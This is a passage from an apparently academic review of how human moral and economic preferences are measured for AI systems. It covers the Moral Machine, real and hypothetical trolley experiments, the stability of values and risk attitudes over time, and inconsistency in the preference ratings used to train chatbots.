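The software combined the factors at random, so the researchers could use conjoint analysis to estimate the effect of each one separately. The effect of age was 0.49, which means visitors spared the young 49 percentage points more often than the elderly. One of the two groups always died, so the young survived about 75% of the time and the elderly about 25%. Visitors also strongly preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer. They had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

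Awad and colleagues suggest that policymakers treat the three strongest preferences as building blocks for rules, or at least as topics they have to discuss. They do not propose to program these averages directly into cars. For example, they warn that regulators who prohibit cars from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, as a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, should expect a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children.

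The visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. Awad and colleagues argue that the data have some external validity because people in countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers more similar to Americans' (a correlation of 0.49). This is good evidence that people did not click at random. But cultural closeness was measured with another survey, so the correlation can't show whether people would accept a car that acted on their choices.

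### An option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the Moral Machine website made people look more willing to discriminate than they are, because it did not let them choose equal treatment. In their main experiment, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain answered questions about how to program an autonomous car. Some had to choose between killing men to save women and killing women to save men, and 87.7% of them saved the women. Others could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally, and 97.9% of them did.

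This option is realistic, since a car can treat men and women equally by not detecting anyone's sex. Bigman and Gray also ask what would happen if the website made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might show a racial bias, but this would not mean that people want cars to discriminate by race.

Many Moral Machine visitors could easily want equal treatment without this being visible in the pooled results. Suppose that 49% of visitors always save the young, while 51% ignore age and so save the young half the time. The young then survive in 74.5% of dilemmas, which matches the published effect. An analyst who applies the logistic rule to the pooled answers would infer that the typical visitor prefers to save the young by a utility gap of about 1.07, even though most visitors don't want age to count. Individual records would not help much, because each session had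 only two dilemmas that focused on age, and a visitor who ignored age would save the young both times in a quarter of sessions.

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues point out that the third option was the only one that did not mention killing. A car that treats everyone equally could be described much less attractively, as one that would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly tested this with 843 Americans, by describing a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But on half of the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the main experiment, and 53.1% now wanted the car to favour people who were crossing legally. The wording therefore seems to affect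 people's answers, though it can't explain the result for sex.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who set a slider for each factor after their 13 dilemmas. The middle position, which meant equal treatment, was the most common for sex, fitness and social status, even though visitors' choices in the dilemmas had favoured people of higher status. For age, most visitors still favoured the young. However, each slider started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference based on their choices in the dilemmas, which may have kept some answers close to those choices.

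The two sides therefore agree about sex and status more than their exchange suggests. They disagree about age, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and the elderly equally. Awad and colleagues allow that people may have one stable set of preferences that the two methods measure differently, or inconsistent preferences that are not yet settled. If preferences are unsettled, many answers may be constructed preferences, which people form while answering from whatever the question makes salient. Better wording could not then uncover what people already wanted, and a developer would have to decide which question is the right one.

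### Five mice or one

Neither the clicks nor the sliders show what people do when a choice has consequences. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested this in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* by staging a dilemma. Students at Ghent University entered a room one at a time and saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never actually delivered a shock.

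Of the 192 students who had to choose between harming one mouse and letting five take the shock, 16% let the five take it. Among 83 others who only read a description of the choice, 34% said they would do the same. The hypothetical version made refusing to harm one mouse to spare five look about twice as common.

One or two weeks earlier, the 192 students had also rated ten imagined dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save several. Students who approved more of the sacrifice felt less doubt and discomfort about their decision and, if they pressed the button, did so faster. But the ratings did not detectably predict whether students pressed the button for the real mice (odds ratio 1.35, where 1 means no link). Ratings did predict choices about imagined mice, with a statistically significant odds ratio of 2.14.

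The mouse study does not establish that people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict their other hypothetical choices but not their behaviour. Anthony Evans and Mark Brandt showed that the odds ratios for these two links do not differ significantly, and Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accept that their study was too small to compare them. They maintain that the group with real mice was large enough to detect a fairly weak link, with an 80% chance of finding a correlation of about 0.15. But an odds ratio of 1.35 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.08, so the study cannot rule out a link of that size.

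No student faced both versions of the mouse dilemma, so we cannot tell whether someone's imagined answer predicts their real choice in the same situation. The ten earlier dilemmas were about people, and most involved more direct violence than pressing a button. Many students also doubted that the shock was real. When asked afterwards, students said they had been 55% sure on average that no shock would come, though leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results.

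Roets and other researchers later ran a similar experiment with human victims. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024), an early account of the study, reports that 438 participants faced a choice involving minor but real physical harm. They could walk up to a person, look them in the eye and press a button to send them the pain, according to Psyche's *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports that answers to imagined dilemmas moderately predicted the real choices. Imagined dilemmas therefore seem to have some predictive value, despite the earlier results with mice.

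Participants in the human experiment made the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to spread the harm evenly among the possible victims. Someone who wants nobody to suffer twice has a clear preference and has to switch to act on it. Researchers who model the two choices as independent would interpret that switch as a mistake or as a sign that the participant hardly cared who was hurt.

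### Money against another person's pain

The student in the mouse experiment gave up nothing by pressing the button. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) tested whether people would give up money to help someone. They gave each participant £20 and had them watch a video of another person receiving electric shocks over 20 rounds. In each round, the participant could pay up to £1 to weaken the shock, and the full £1 stopped it. At the end, participants could multiply whatever they had left by a random number up to ten. The other person worked for the researchers and the video was a recording, but participants believed they were watching the shocks live.

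The 20 people who faced a real choice between keeping money and protecting another person from shocks kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people, who only read a short description of the experiment, said they would keep £1.53 on average. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% predicted the opposite, that people would do more to protect the other person when the shocks were real.

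Part of this gap probably comes from the written question, which asked people whether they would spend their £20 to prevent all the shocks or keep the money. The published average and spread match what we would see if 24 of the 26 people kept nothing and the other two kept everything. In the real version, participants could compromise in each of the 20 rounds, for example by paying 40p to make a shock milder. Someone who did that every round would keep £12, and it is hard to say how they should answer the written question.

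FeldmanHall and colleagues then made the imagined version more realistic in three steps. They wrote a longer description, had people work through all 20 rounds on a computer, and then had them also meet the other person and feel a mild sample shock. People kept more at each step. In the most realistic version, imagined and real choices did not differ detectably, even though the imagined choices involved no real money. But with only 15 people in one group and 20 in the other, a difference of £3 could easily have gone undetected.

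These experiments suggest that a detailed imagined choice can estimate a group's average behaviour much better than a short description can. They can't show whether imagined choices predict an individual's real ones, because different people took part in each version.

### Votes on citizenship and choices about health

Some surveys have matched real decisions closely. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, used data from Swiss towns that held referendums on individual applications for citizenship. Voters received an official description of each applicant. The researchers gave survey respondents similar descriptions of invented applicants and compared how much each attribute, such as country of origin, affected support in the survey and in the referendums.

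In the most accurate survey design, respondents judged two immigrants side by side. Hainmueller and colleagues report that its estimates of each attribute's effect were, on average, within two percentage points of the real effects. This is impressive, especially since people might want to hide their prejudices on this subject. But the comparison doesn't cover the overall level of support, so the survey could still be wrong about whether most applicants win their vote.

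Surveys about health have a more mixed record. In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose between imagined treatments or services that differ in features such as cost and waiting time, and can often decline them all. *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) pooled six studies that compared predictions from such surveys with what people did. The predictions were right for 88% of people who accepted the real option, but for only 34% of those who declined it (95% confidence interval 23% to 46%).

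The table shows what these two rates would mean for 100 people offered a vaccine, if the rates stayed the same however popular the vaccine was.

| People who accept the vaccine | People predicted to accept it | People whose choice is predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 45 |
| 50 | 77 | 61 |
| 80 | 84 | 77 |

If 80 people accept, the survey's forecast of the total is nearly right, but it predicts only 77 people's choices correctly, whereas guessing that everybody would accept would be right about 80. If only 20 accept, a clinic that relied on the survey would order more than three times as many doses as it needed. The forecasts barely change with the vaccine's popularity, so a good match at one clinic is weak evidence of how well the method will work at another.

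### Why some imagined choices predict better than others

The Swiss survey resembled the real vote in several ways that could explain its success. Voters were used to deciding who should become a citizen, and the survey gave them the same kind of information as the official descriptions. Voting on an applicant also required almost no sacrifice from the voter, just like answering the survey. Getting vaccinated, by contrast, takes time and can hurt. Accepting an imagined vaccine involves neither, which may be why so many people accept in surveys and decline in real life. Quaife and colleagues add that people may be more or less attentive in a survey than when the decision is real.

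Familiarity alone does not seem to be enough to make imagined choices match real ones, because choices about health are familiar to most adults and the two still differ. Financial cost does not fully explain the difference either, since the mouse dilemma cost students no money and their real choices still differed from their imagined ones. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people with no experience of such a situation misjudge what they would do, or that they answer hypothetical questions partly to look good. The studies differ in too many ways for comparing them to settle which feature matters most. FeldmanHall and colleagues came closest by changing the imagined version in steps, but their steps changed both the options and how vivid the situation was.

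Choices in the Moral Machine resemble a regulator's in that neither the visitor nor the regulator personally bears the consequences. The resemblance is weaker in how familiar the choices are and how closely the options match. Visitors also knew exactly who was on the road and who would die, whereas a real car would have only uncertain estimates of both.

The Swiss result is encouraging for a regulator who sets one rule for all cars, because errors by individual respondents matter little if they cancel out. The evidence is weaker for a personal assistant with a single user. The strongest support is the moderate link between hypothetical and real choices in the experiment with human victims. Some of the mismatch in that experiment may be ordinary inconsistency, since people don't always give the same answer when asked the same hypothetical kidney question twice.

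When imagined and real choices differ, the imagined one is not always wrong. In a commentary on the mouse experiment, Michał Białek and colleagues argue that few people will ever face such a dilemma, but many will judge those who do, and that imagined dilemmas can reveal those judgements. Bostyn and Roets largely agree. Self-driving cars are a good example, because the public will judge their choices instead of making them. The best test of the Moral Machine would therefore be how people react after a real crash, rather than which way human drivers swerve. For the £20, it is less clear whether an assistant should follow the imagined choice or the real one. Someone who says they would pay to spare a stranger pain, and then keeps £12, may have learned what they really want, or may have given in to a temptation that they would like the assistant to resist.

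## How stable values and economic preferences are over time and across tasks

An AI system always acts on people's preferences some time after it learns them. The answers to the kidney survey, for example, are now about ten years old. Whether the delay matters depends on what the system needs to stay the same:

- The average of a population. A regulator who sets one rule for all cars needs little more than this.
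- The ranking of individuals. If Dan is more generous than Ana this year, he should still be more generous in two years.
- One person's own answers. Dan should give about as much as he did before, and care about the same things most.
- The agreement between measures. If Dan looks generous in one game, he should also look generous in another game or on a questionnaire.

Suppose four people divide £10 in a dictator game and do so again two years later. The table shows two invented outcomes.

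| | First gift | Second gift, if people change places | Second gift, if everyone gives £1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £1 | £3 | £2 |
| Ben | £2 | £1 | £3 |
| Cara | £3 | £4 | £4 |
| Dan | £4 | £2 | £5 |
| Average | £2.50 | £2.50 | £3.50 |

If the amounts people give are randomly reshuffled among them the second time, the average stays the same, but the correlation between first and second gifts is about zero. If everyone gives £1 more the second time, the correlation is 1, even though the average has risen and nobody has given the same amount twice. *Temporal stability of risk preference measures* describes a laboratory experiment that measured attitudes to risk at two times and found something like the first case. Average attitudes were remarkably stable, but individuals' attitudes were not.

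### Broad values over several years

Much of the research on values uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who proposed ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. In his Portrait Values Questionnaire, people read short descriptions of different people, such as someone who cares about being successful, and rate how similar each person is to them.

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave this questionnaire to 270 young adults three times at four-year intervals. The average correlation across the ten values was 0.69 between the first and second rounds and 0.77 between the second and third. With 270 people, a single correlation of 0.69 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.75. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.69 means that if we pick two people at random, the one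 who cared more about achievement in the first round will still care more about it four years later in about 74% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

Studies with larger samples of adults produced similar results. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 people aged 25 to 75 for three years and described their value priorities as highly stable. The exception was conservation values (security, conformity and tradition) among women, which were most stable at age 50 and less stable afterwards. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* found that how people ranked relative to one another was nearly as stable over three years for values as for personality traits.

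Teenagers' values change more. *Stability and change of basic personal values*, a study of late adolescence, reports correlations between 0.30 and 0.56 over three years. Each teenager's order of priorities at different times correlated at 0.66 on average, but part of that agreement comes from priorities that most people share. If nearly everyone puts kindness above power, even two strangers will have similar priorities. The correlation was 0.45 for the part that was distinctive to each person.

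Values can correlate highly over three or four years and still change slowly. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels, one covering 18 years and the other 26. Up to the age of 40, all the broad groups of values changed. People came to care more about others' welfare and about security and tradition, and less about success and power. The longer panel represents the German population but used an older questionnaire, while the shorter one followed highly educated peace activists. Both panels show these trends, which makes it less likely that the questionnaire or the choice of participants explains them. A system that learned someone's values when they were 25 should therefore not treat those values as unchanged at 40, even if the person's rank among people of the same age has hardly moved.

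### Types of players

Researchers have fewer long records of social preferences. For the longest one discussed here, Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Nam (2014), in *Social preferences are stable over long periods of time*, observed the same people in rural Vietnam on four occasions between 2005 and 2011. People made real voluntary contributions on two occasions, once in money and once in labour, and took part in experiments on the other two. They found a strong positive correlation between people's contributions over time, with and without controlling for other characteristics. This result is more encouraging than the lack of any such link in Sierra Leone, though it does not show that anyone kept giving the same amount.

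Social preferences also seem to stay stable through a few months of political tension. *On the Stability of Social Preferences in Inter-Group Conflict* measured how Austrians treated members of their own group and the opposing group one week before, one week after and three months after the heated 2016 presidential election. Their preferences were largely stable.

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, fitted a model in which people can care about others' payoffs and about returning kind or unkind treatment. They found three types of players, none of them purely selfish, and the types were stable over time. According to the 2016 version, knowing people's types substantially improved predictions of their behaviour in other games. Using a separate estimate for each person added little or nothing to those predictions.

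Noise may explain why. Suppose people of Ruth's type have guilt weights that vary around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, but an estimate of one person's weight has an error of 0.15. The share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences is

0.05² / (0.05² + 0.15²) = 0.10

If Ruth's choices suggest a weight of 0.50, the best guess is 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.32, almost the same as the average of 0.30 for her type. With so little data about Ruth, an analyst could identify her type, use its average, and lose almost no accuracy.

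### Attitudes to risk

Economists usually measure attitudes to risk with tasks such as choosing between lotteries, while psychologists more often ask people about themselves. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 579,114 people from 33 panels and sorted 358 measures into three categories. Propensity questions ask how willing people are to take risks. Frequency questions ask how often they do something risky, such as drinking alcohol. In behavioural tasks, people choose between gambles or decide how far to pump up a simulated balloon.

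| | Reliability (95% interval) | Average correlation with other measures in the same category (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity questions | 0.61 (0.52–0.70) | 0.41 (0.39–0.43) |
| Frequency questions | 0.60 (0.42–0.78) | 0.21 (0.19–0.23) |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.25 (0.17–0.34) | 0.20 (0.17–0.24) |

Reliability here roughly means test-retest reliability over an interval too short for anyone to change. A reliability of 0.25 is very low. At that level, if we pick two people at random, the one who takes more risks in the first session will also take more risks in the second only about 58% of the time.

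Among the frequency questions, reliability ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical behaviour. It varied less among the tasks, and even the most reliable group, investment tasks, reached only 0.33.

Correlations for the questions fell considerably as the years between measurements increased. Correlations for the tasks fell less, but they were low even when the measurements were close together. This suggests that most of the variation in tasks is noise or depends on the moment. If attitudes to risk were simply changing quickly, people would answer a task consistently within a week and differently after five years.

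### Why tasks are less stable than questionnaires

Tasks measure risk preferences less reliably than propensity and frequency measures, even though most tasks consist of several choices and most of the other measures are a single question. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that people who rate their willingness to take risks can draw on memories of many occasions, and that a task would need many rounds to match this. Tasks may also structure the situation so tightly that people behave alike. The smaller the real differences between people, the more easily a few careless choices can hide them.

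Questionnaire answers may also be stable because people keep describing themselves the same way, however they behave. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that other people's ratings of a person's values were no less stable over three years than the person's own ratings, which is some evidence against this explanation. But friends can also keep a fixed view of someone, so the result is not conclusive.

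### Why measures of the same preference disagree

The average correlation between risk measures from different categories was about 0.1 or lower. Random error limits how high such correlations can be. Two tasks with reliabilities of 0.25 can correlate at 0.25 at most, so the average correlation of 0.20 between tasks is close to the maximum. Propensity and frequency questions, however, could correlate at up to about 0.6, so random error cannot explain why they agree so little. Across all pairs of measures, Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in agreement. Agreement depended more on whether the two measures belonged to the same category and concerned the same part of life, such as health or gambling.

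Measures of risk-taking are also affected by things other than a taste for risk. Someone without a car cannot drive dangerously, and someone who smokes every day may be addicted. Choices in a lottery task depend partly on how well a person handles probabilities. That skill probably changes little from month to month, so it could make the task more reliable without making it a better measure of what the person wants.

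Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures and also found weak correlations between propensity questions and tasks. But people's answers to the propensity questions shared a general factor, or common tendency, that was highly stable over time and carried over to how often they did risky things. This is consistent with the low averages in the meta-analysis, because combining many questions removes much of what is peculiar to each, just as combining several cooperation games made them better at predicting questionnaire answers.

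A financial assistant could therefore learn something about its user's general appetite for risk from a long questionnaire. It would be a mistake to replace the questionnaire with a balloon game just because both are said to measure "risk preference".

### Settled dispositions and lasting change

When a person's answer changes, the person may have had a change of mind or may only have given an unusual answer that day. Two measurements cannot distinguish these explanations. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, show how a third can. In their active updating model, each answer starts from the previous one:

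y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t)

In their settled dispositions model, it starts from a baseline U that stays fixed during the study:

y(t) = U + v(t)

y(t) is the answer at time t, and v(t) is everything that affects it at that time, including mistakes. These influences last in the updating model but are gone by the next measurement in the settled model.

Suppose Ruth rates her willingness to take risks at 3 out of 10 and, two years later, at 7. The updating model predicts that she will say 7 again next time. The settled model predicts 5, because both of her earlier answers are equally good evidence of her baseline. With data on many people, an analyst can estimate which prediction is closer:

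predicted y(3) = α + β[φ·y(2) + (1 − φ)·y(1)]

If φ is 0.5, the first and second answers are equally informative about the third, as the settled model implies. If φ is close to 1, almost only the second answer matters, so changes tend to last. β measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and α is a constant.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour in the US General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of adults three times each between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of updating for 75 of the measures, and most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

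Of 2,259 people asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all the changes were temporary, about half of these people, or 129, would repeat their second answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. That number is probably too low, because some of those who really changed their minds would have been among the 129 anyway. If everyone who really changed kept the new answer and half of the others repeated it by chance, 37 people changed their minds, which is still only 1.6% of the sample.

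Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, tested the settled and updating models on all three of each person's answers instead of only predicting the third. In the settled model, the first and third answers correlate as strongly as the first and second. In the simplest updating model, the correlation weakens over time, so if neighbouring answers correlate at 0.6, the first and third correlate at only 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). They analysed each group of interviewees separately, giving 536 datasets. The settled model fitted better in 71% of these and the updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. A model in which neither people's baselines nor the population's average changed fitted acceptably in 83% of the datasets.

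Lasting changes were more common where something outside the person kept the change in place. For example, someone who buys a gun usually still has it two years later, and someone who joins a church makes friends there. People also made lasting changes in their views on gay rights, a prominent political issue at the time. For confidence in the executive branch of government, φ was 0.95 in the group whose first two interviews fell on either side of Barack Obama's election, but 0.57 in the group interviewed entirely during his presidency. Many people in the first group may have wanted the same things from a president throughout but been judging a different president.

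The two models call for different treatment of old data. An assistant that always follows Ruth's latest answer will keep reacting to noise if her disposition is settled, while one that averages all her answers will be slow to notice if she has changed her mind. The survey results favour averaging for most attitudes, with more weight on recent answers after a major life event and for younger people, who updated more on some questions.

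There are two reasons for caution. First, each group took part for only four years, and a change that affects 1% of people every two years could affect about 10% over twenty. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that longer panels increasingly show changes in attitudes and values after major life transitions. Second, people can count as "settled" without holding a firm opinion, because someone with a non-attitude, who has no opinion and answers more or less at random, never makes a lasting change. A φ of 0.5 is therefore reassuring only if β is high.

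### Broad values or specific choices

Adults' broad values are stable enough to support inferences over several years, unlike their choices in a single session of a risk task. But an AI system can rarely act on a broad value alone. Two people who both say that helping others is very important to them may disagree about whether to give a charity collector £1 or £5, or whether a 30-year-old should get a kidney before a 70-year-old. The system needs data on specific choices to learn what each person prefers in such cases.

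Repetition can make measures of specific choices much more reliable. If a task has a reliability of 0.25 and its errors are independent between sessions, the average of five sessions has a reliability of 0.63, about the same as a single propensity question. However, averaging five sessions of a balloon task will do little to reveal how someone wants to invest a pension.

The most defensible approach is therefore to infer preferences narrowly, from repeated choices of the kind the system will make. An assistant that invests for Ruth could ask her about realistic investments several times over a few months, then check her answers against her broad values. If she consistently rates security as her most important value but her choices imply that she enjoys gambling with her savings, the assistant has good reason to ask her again before it buys anything.

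## Repeated moral choices and ratings collected to train AI

Developers usually ask a person each question only once, so they cannot tell whether the person would give the same answer the next day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this with choices like those in the kidney survey. They asked people online to make 60 choices between pairs of kidney patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features changed to make the pairs harder to recognise.

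The researchers calculated each person's response stability for each repeated pair:

response stability = times the person made their more frequent choice / times the pair appeared

If Ruth picks patient A in 7 of 10 presentations, her response stability is 0.7 and her response instability is 0.3. Stability cannot fall below 0.5, and someone who answers ten presentations by flipping a coin will average about 0.62, because one side usually comes up more than five times. If Ruth has a 70% chance of picking A each time, any two of her answers will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so one answer predicts the next less well than a stability of 0.7 might suggest.

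The larger of the two studies analysed 52 people. They repeated their usual choice 99% of the time on three pairs where nearly everybody favoured the same patient, and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs. Instability on the controversial pairs is listed as 10% to 18% in the paper's abstract, but as 10% to 15% in its tables and discussion. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

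Keswani and colleagues ran a similar study with patients who differed on up to eight features. They analysed the 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% depending on the pair, and was higher when each patient was better on some features and worse on others. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but dropped out before the third session. If they were less conscientious than those who stayed, the true figures are higher.

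### Hard choices and careless ones

Haste does not seem to explain most of the changes. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair. They also had to confirm every choice in a pop-up window, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

A better explanation is that people change their answers more often when the choice is close. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry rule to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature. As the rule predicts, people were less stable when those weights gave the two patients similar scores (the correlation between stability and the difference in scores was 0.43).

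Someone who is nearly indifferent between two chocolate bars can reasonably pick either, but when the choice is who gets a kidney, Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients are not indifferent. Developers also need hard cases the most, because these cases show where a person's choice switches from one patient to the other.

Pooling everyone's answers removes some of this noise, because random changes mostly cancel out over hundreds of answers. In one controversial pair, people chose patient A 52.9% of the time, and Boerstler and colleagues argue that the instability makes it hard to be sure that A was the group's choice. The small sample is a bigger source of doubt, since a different 52 people could have moved the figure by about ten percentage points in either direction. Pooling doesn't help an assistant that has to learn one person's preferences.

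### Comparing models from different sessions

To see whether people's priorities changed too, Keswani and colleagues compared the models they had fitted to each session's 60 answers. They had each pair of models predict the person's choices in 10,000 random comparisons and calculated their model stability:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

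If two of Ruth's models agree on 85% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, her model stability is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.70. Models agreed slightly less when more time had passed between sessions (a correlation of −0.12).

Some of this disagreement arises because a model fitted to 60 answers is imprecise. Boerstler and colleagues measured this imprecision by simulating people who always followed the same rule. Models from different sessions agreed on 89% of comparisons for the simulated people and 80% for real ones, uncorrected for chance agreement. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's models might therefore have appeared even if the person had never changed.

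The same study found that models of two different people agreed on 73% of comparisons, six points less than two models of the same person. This gap understates how much more consistent people are with themselves than with others. The researchers fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, but fitted the models of the same person to one session each, so fitting errors lowered the same-person figure more.

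Instability makes people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on each measure. On both measures, 147 people were in the more stable half and 153 were in the less stable half. When neural networks were trained on one person's choices, their error rates were 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 that the researchers trained on everyone's answers together, but this model was less accurate for all groups.

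Some of the gap is unavoidable. If Ruth departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, a model that always predicts her usual answer will be wrong about 20% of her choices, though its predictions may still match what she wants. More worryingly, in three of four tests, errors for the less stable group increased with the number of questions since training. Constant random noise would not make a model less accurate over time, so some of these people's priorities had probably shifted, or they had become more careless.

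### Answers without a settled preference

The analyst has so far assumed that anyone who gives an answer has at least a weak preference, which social scientists have doubted for decades. Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were often close to random (recounted in Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). Many people seemed to be giving non-attitudes, answers with no real opinion behind them, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

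Other people do care about the question but work out their answer only when asked. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), people would choose a gamble with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize, then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. A common explanation is that choosing makes people think about the chance of winning, while naming a price makes them think about the size of the prize. Slovic later described such preferences as constructed. People's answers contain some information about what they care about, but the method of asking affects which preference they report.

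A choice model that treats all inconsistency as random error can get both cases wrong. Suppose 100 raters compare chatbot answers A and B, and an analyst applies the logistic rule to the pooled results.

| What the raters want | Share choosing A | Inferred utility gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone mildly prefers A | 70% | 0.85 |
| 40 people firmly prefer A, and 60 have no opinion and choose at random | 70% | 0.85 |
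| 40 people firmly prefer B, and 60 have no opinion and pick A because it is longer | 60% | 0.41 |
| The instructions affect everyone: 80% choose A with one wording and 30% with another | 55%, if half the data comes from each wording | 0.20 |

The analyst cannot distinguish the first two cases unless each person answers more than once. In the third case, everyone who has an opinion prefers B, and more data will only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. In the last case, the 55% does not describe how people respond to either wording. A developer who used only the first wording would infer a gap of 1.39 and have no sign that anything was wrong.

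### Ratings of chatbots and harmful requests

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that data used to train AI contains many answers of both kinds. They studied PRISM, in which people from diverse backgrounds score chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which people score how harmful it would be to answer a request. Both datasets use a 100-point scale. In *Putting the H Back in RLHF*, a talk that introduced PRISM, Kirk had already asked what happens when people disagree with themselves.

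Few people in these datasets rated exactly the same thing twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

These percentages don't show how often people change their minds. The prompt and the chatbot's answer were both identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs. In the others, the person may have given different scores because one answer was better. A wider search of PRISM with the same similarity threshold found 43,933 pairs, of which 55% were inconsistent. The paper does not explain why this differs from the 20%.

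The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It comes from seven pairs of requests that about 100 people rated, and in four of those pairs the researchers considered one request more harmful than the other. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the person scored that request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should.

The share of pairs counted as inconsistent also depends on the threshold. Besides the 15-point threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues tried thresholds based on how much each person's scores usually varied. In the wider PRISM search, raising the threshold from one standard deviation to two reduced the share from 46% to 21%.

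The three remaining pairs of requests in PluriHarms are better evidence because the researchers judged that each pair was the same request in different words.

| Subject of the request | Average harm score for each wording | People whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
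| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

For the app, individuals often gave very different scores to the two wordings, but the differences cancelled out, so the averages were almost the same. For the reactor, they did not cancel out, and one wording scored 15 points higher on average. One person gave the higher-scoring wording 100 and the other 0. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. The higher-scoring wording mentions ignoring alarms, while the other mentions maximising power output, and some raters may have thought the second had a more innocent purpose.

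### Forty-four repeats and a filter

PRISM also contains 44 cases in which one person gave different scores to the same answer from the same chatbot. For instance, one person gave a friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes in using the scale and one as a real but unsettled opinion.

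The researchers picked these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are. They also classified the cases by their own view of which subjects people could have preferences about. They thought nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they put all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges under non-attitudes. That is a sensible guess, but it means the link between subject and category is not independent evidence for the theory. The person who rated the greeting at 10 may have had a reason, such as comparing it with a better reply.

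The paper's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent raters changes whether the majority considers a request harmful for 18.6% of requests. This result uses another measure of inconsistency, which does not require any repeated questions. The researchers grouped the requests in PluriHarms by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person

inconsistency ratio = variance of scores within a theme / variance expected in a random group of that person's scores

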